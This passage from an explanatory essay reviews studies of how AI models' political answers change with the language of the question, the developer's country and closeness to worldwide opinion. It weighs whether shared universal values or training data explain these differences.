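These results support the view that developers' choices matter, but less than a company might want. If xAI aimed for a model without the usual lean, it succeeded in role-play but not on two party questionnaires. xAI's post-training may have changed how Grok argues and what it emphasises, while its choices between fixed options may still follow pretraining text that resembles other developers'. Only xAI has the data to check this explanation.

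### The language of the question

Asking the same model a question in different languages is a cleaner test than comparing models from different countries, because the model and its developer stay the same. If the model's answer comes from universal values, translating the question correctly should not change the answer.

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the instructions in each. In English, nearly all the models gave strongly left-libertarian answers, and those from the largest versions of Qwen 3 and Aya-Expanse were among the most extreme. The larger models gave left-libertarian answers in most other languages too. The main exceptions were Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian, where answers were nearer the centre or, in some cases, on the authoritarian right. The smaller Aya-Expanse model's answers in Turkish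 were firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant.

Unusable answers may have distorted some of these positions, especially in Persian, where the larger Aya-Expanse model often failed to pick an option. In Turkish, both Aya-Expanse models almost always picked one, so unusable answers cannot explain their Turkish results. Differences in the website's translations of the propositions could explain some of the variation.

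Larger models' positions mostly varied less from language to language, but more of the differences between languages were statistically significant. Of the 91 possible pairs of the study's 14 languages, the smallest Qwen model differed significantly on the social axis in 16 and the largest in 43. The likely reason is that larger models vary less from one phrasing to another, so even a small difference between languages can be detected. For most languages in this study, translation changes how far left a large model's answers are more than which side they are on. However, the languages were mostly European and did not include Chinese or Arabic.

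Territorial disputes show much larger effects. Alali and colleagues asked seven models about seven disputes in the languages of both sides, and the answer reversed between languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured Greece's claim in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Some reversals are probably noise, because the researchers used a high temperature and some models' answers also changed between paraphrases in English. But models tended to support the side whose language they were using, which random noise would not explain.

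Reversals like these are hard to reconcile with the universals view. Greeks and Turks both think that people should respect property, but they disagree about whose property the islands are. A value they share cannot explain why a model gives the Greek answer in Greek and the Turkish answer in Turkish. On the training view, the answers differ because most Greek writing about the islands supports Greece and most Turkish writing supports Turkey.

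American models show a similar pattern on Chinese subjects. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither model's developer is subject to Chinese censorship, but much of the Chinese text available for training was written under it. Pan and Xu also found that all the models they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, though the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

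Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. Alali and colleagues think the strong effect of language points to the pretraining text. Bladon (2026) argues in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Either answer would fit the training view, but the difference matters in practice because a company can redo post-training much more cheaply than pretraining.

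Language effects don't always reflect the opinions of the people who speak the language. Barmettler put his 48 Swiss referendums to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Qwen and Grok on 83% each, DeepSeek on 81%, Command A on 77%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%.

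These percentages depend partly on how often each model voted Yes. Grok voted No so often that its answers would have matched in all four languages on about 61% of the votes even if it had ignored the proposals. Qwen voted Yes about half the time, so its answers would have matched on only 12.5% of the votes in the same way, which makes its score of 83% stronger evidence of a stable view than Grok's identical score. GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency may be partly due to remembering the official results, since it matched all but one of them.

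Most of the instability was in how readily the models answered Yes. Llama answered Yes to 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral's share was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union, but the models' French and German answers did not differ in the same way. The test gives no sign that the models' answers reflected the views of each language community, as they seemed to in the territorial disputes, though it could easily have missed a moderate link. The instability more likely came from a poor grasp of some languages or a tendency to agree in them.

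Kurtulus and Kruspe found another effect that has little to do with ideology. ChatGPT's agreement with the Greens rose from 58% in English to 84% in German, but its agreement with the AfD also rose, from 11% to 26%, and the ranking of the parties by agreement hardly changed. The models answered "neutral" more often than the parties did, and a neutral answer seldom matches a party's position. If ChatGPT gave fewer neutral answers in German, it would have matched more parties without changing sides.

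### Closeness to people around the world

The universals view also predicts that models' answers resemble the opinions of people everywhere. Early evidence contradicted this. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models with those of people in many countries. The models' answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance decreased as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased (a correlation of −0.70).

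Those models are several generations old, and later work suggests that the result depends on the language. Dolan describes a study from the MIT Sloan School of Management, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which models' answers were more individualistic and analytical in English and focused more on relationships and context in Chinese. A model that resembles Americans in English may therefore resemble them less in Chinese. The study is only indirect evidence about moral and political verdicts, because it concerns styles of thinking and social orientation.

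Buyl and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. The main axis of their map runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Models were on the progressive side in English, French and Spanish, and on the conservative nationalist side in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. If the answers in each language partly reflect what people write in it, English answers cannot represent opinion worldwide. Alali and colleagues asked nine models in English whether religion should play a role in social life and politics, among other issues. Seven answered no, on a question that sharply divides religious and secular societies.

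The prediction is also hard to satisfy in principle on contested questions. If 55% of the world's adults favour a policy, a model that always gives the same answer can agree with at most 55% of adults. To match worldwide opinion, it would have to give each answer in roughly the same proportion as people do. A model that matched the pattern people in 42 countries shared on moral dilemmas would not have to take a particular side in a dispute over wages or migration.

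### Which predictions survive

Models from different developers and countries mostly take the same side on the domestic politics of European countries, as the universals view predicts. But the best evidence comes from fixed-choice questionnaires, and the models agree less in role-play and on the Swiss referendums. The overall agreement is also consistent with the training view, so the results on national origin don't favor either explanation.

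The universals view wrongly predicts that models will agree on disputes between states and on subjects that a government censors. Models' answers follow the developer's country, the language of the question or both, even on matters such as the ownership of islands and the treatment of minorities, where all sides appeal to shared values. The training view explains these differences well. Translating a question is a small change that can reverse the answer, which also supports the view that answers depend on how a question is asked. But that view does not by itself explain why models tend to favour the side whose language they are using.

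The universals view is strongest on questions where there is little dispute about the answer. All nine models in Alali and colleagues' study, including DeepSeek, said that women should have the same rights as men and that workers in the Gulf monarchies are not treated fairly. But in many countries the consensus on equal rights for women, like the rejection of child labour, is fairly recent.

The training view is hard to refute with the existing evidence, because it can explain agreement by similar data and disagreement by different data. An experiment that fixed the data in advance could test it. Researchers could train one model on Chinese text written before Western chatbots existed and another on English text from the same period, measure the political lean of each collection, and post-train both models on identical examples with no political content. If both models then gave the same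 left-leaning answers to the Swiss questionnaire although only the English text leaned left, that would be strong evidence against the training view.
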